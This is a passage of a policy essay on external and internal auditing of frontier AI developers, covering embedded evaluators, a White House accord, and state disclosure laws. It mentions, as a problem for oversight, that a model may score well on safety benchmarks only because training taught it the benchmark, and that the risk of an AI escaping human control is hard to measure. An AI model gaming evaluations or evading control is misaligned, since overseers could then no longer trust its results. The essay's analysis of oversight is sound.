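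Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, may get the deepest technical access of the four. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it is hard to call it an audit. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The possibility of being bought by a client gives an assessor a reason to stay on good terms with it.

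Researchers have criticised the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

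Even limited access has produced information that outsiders could hardly have obtained otherwise, including METR's reports of gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring and of faster progress at Anthropic. A stronger complaint is that OpenAI decides which access requests to grant, and Apollo and Transluce can tell the public about refusals but can't overrule them.

### The White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic let these evaluators in voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 they also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed to dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

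- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. The accord also does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, or give an auditor such a narrow task that the biggest risks fell outside it.

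The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards that an auditor would check. The companies will write those standards themselves, so an auditor could find that a company had met all of its standards even if they were too weak, as can happen with ISO/IEC 42001.

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the assessments do meet those commitments, a short pilot on a few models might count as hiring an external auditor. A better commitment would specify a minimum scope and a date for the first public report.

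### What California and New York require

State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

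They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but generally gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

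Neither law requires an independent audit, but a developer that uses no outside evaluators must disclose this. The EU's Code of Practice does ask its signatories for outside evaluation, with exceptions. The two laws also leave out some risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots.

Disclosure laws can still make audits more useful. Once a company publishes a framework, an auditor can check whether the company follows it, and readers can check whether the auditor skipped anything. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but without an audit, the state will often have to rely on an employee to report them.

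### Are there enough auditors?

The work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks to answer one question. Six companies now need an auditor by the end of December. METR already works with two of them, and few other organisations have similar experience.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

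In May, METR (2026) nevertheless published a review finding that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support a conclusion in its risk report, even though METR agreed with the conclusion. This public criticism counts against the idea that METR simply approves whatever it sees. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that depends on the company's permission may hesitate to enter a seriously damaging dispute.

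One answer to the shortage is for a lead auditor to bring in specialists on biology or computer security from other organisations, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Larger firms are also entering the field. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

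That money will bring in more people, but it also worsens the payment problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. If the six signatories of the accord paid into a common fund that assigned auditors to them, no auditor would depend on a single client. The signatories could start this without waiting for Congress to create an overseer like the PCAOB.

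### Secrets and false comfort

Developers have good reasons to protect some information. A competitor could copy a training method, and someone with a stolen model could use it to cause harm. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on site, on the company's equipment and under strict confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

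None of this helps readers who must judge a conclusion without seeing its evidence. A company can send an unredacted report to its board or a regulator, so that at least one other group can check the auditor's reasoning. A regulator is the better choice, because the board has its own reasons to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce provides for sharing the unredacted report only with the board committee.

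*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that even full access would leave a deeper problem, because people are talking about "auditing" before the science is ready to support it. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and developers seldom make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good results on a safety benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra thinks researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write good standards, and that heavy redaction slows this process.

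This objection is strong against an auditor declaring a frontier developer safe, but much weaker against narrower findings. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI deception to establish whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether its monitoring covers all its agents, or whether a manager released a model before the safety team had finished. Enron's investors would have gained a lot from plain facts about who ran its partnerships. A company may advertise a narrow finding as a general approval, so the audit report should state its scope and its AAL on the first page.

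### Findings that go out of date

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered part of Anthropic's August risk report and concerned the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, when Anthropic had newer models.

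Brundage and colleagues accept that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose matching the checks to how fast each thing changes. An auditor might review the company's decision-making once a year, examine each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to detect changes in filters or tools. If the software detected that someone had given an agent access to email, for example, any finding that depended on the agent not having that access would lapse automatically.

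This works well for changes that a computer can detect, but it won't raise an alarm if managers start taking warnings less seriously. Evaluators who work in the building are more likely to notice that. They could also tell the company about a problem the same day, while the public waits for a report to be redacted. A short public notice that an earlier finding no longer holds would reveal few secrets and could appear much sooner than the full report.

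### The case for internal auditors

A developer could also employ its own auditors, separate from the people who build and test its models. These internal auditors could do much of the routine checking, though they wouldn't replace outside auditors. They can follow a model from its first training run to its release, and because they are employees, sharing trade secrets with them adds much less risk than sharing them with outsiders. They can also check a month later whether anyone fixed the problem they found. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have an internal audit function.

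The best-known success came at WorldCom in 2002, when the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team uncovered false accounting that Arthur Andersen had missed. WorldCom's finance chief, who was responsible for the fraud, asked her to postpone the work, but she was able to take it to the board's audit committee instead of relying on him.

Internal auditors are still first-party assessors, and their employer can promote or dismiss them. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA were in a similar position when they kept quiet about MCAS. AI developers' internal auditors should therefore report to independent directors, who should also set the auditors' pay and decide whether to dismiss them.

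Outsiders could then repeat a random sample of the internal auditors' checks, like the back-checks in Gujarat. This would take far fewer outside auditors than examining every update. The outsiders could also spend more time on questions that insiders may be reluctant to ask, such as whether the managers should have released the model.
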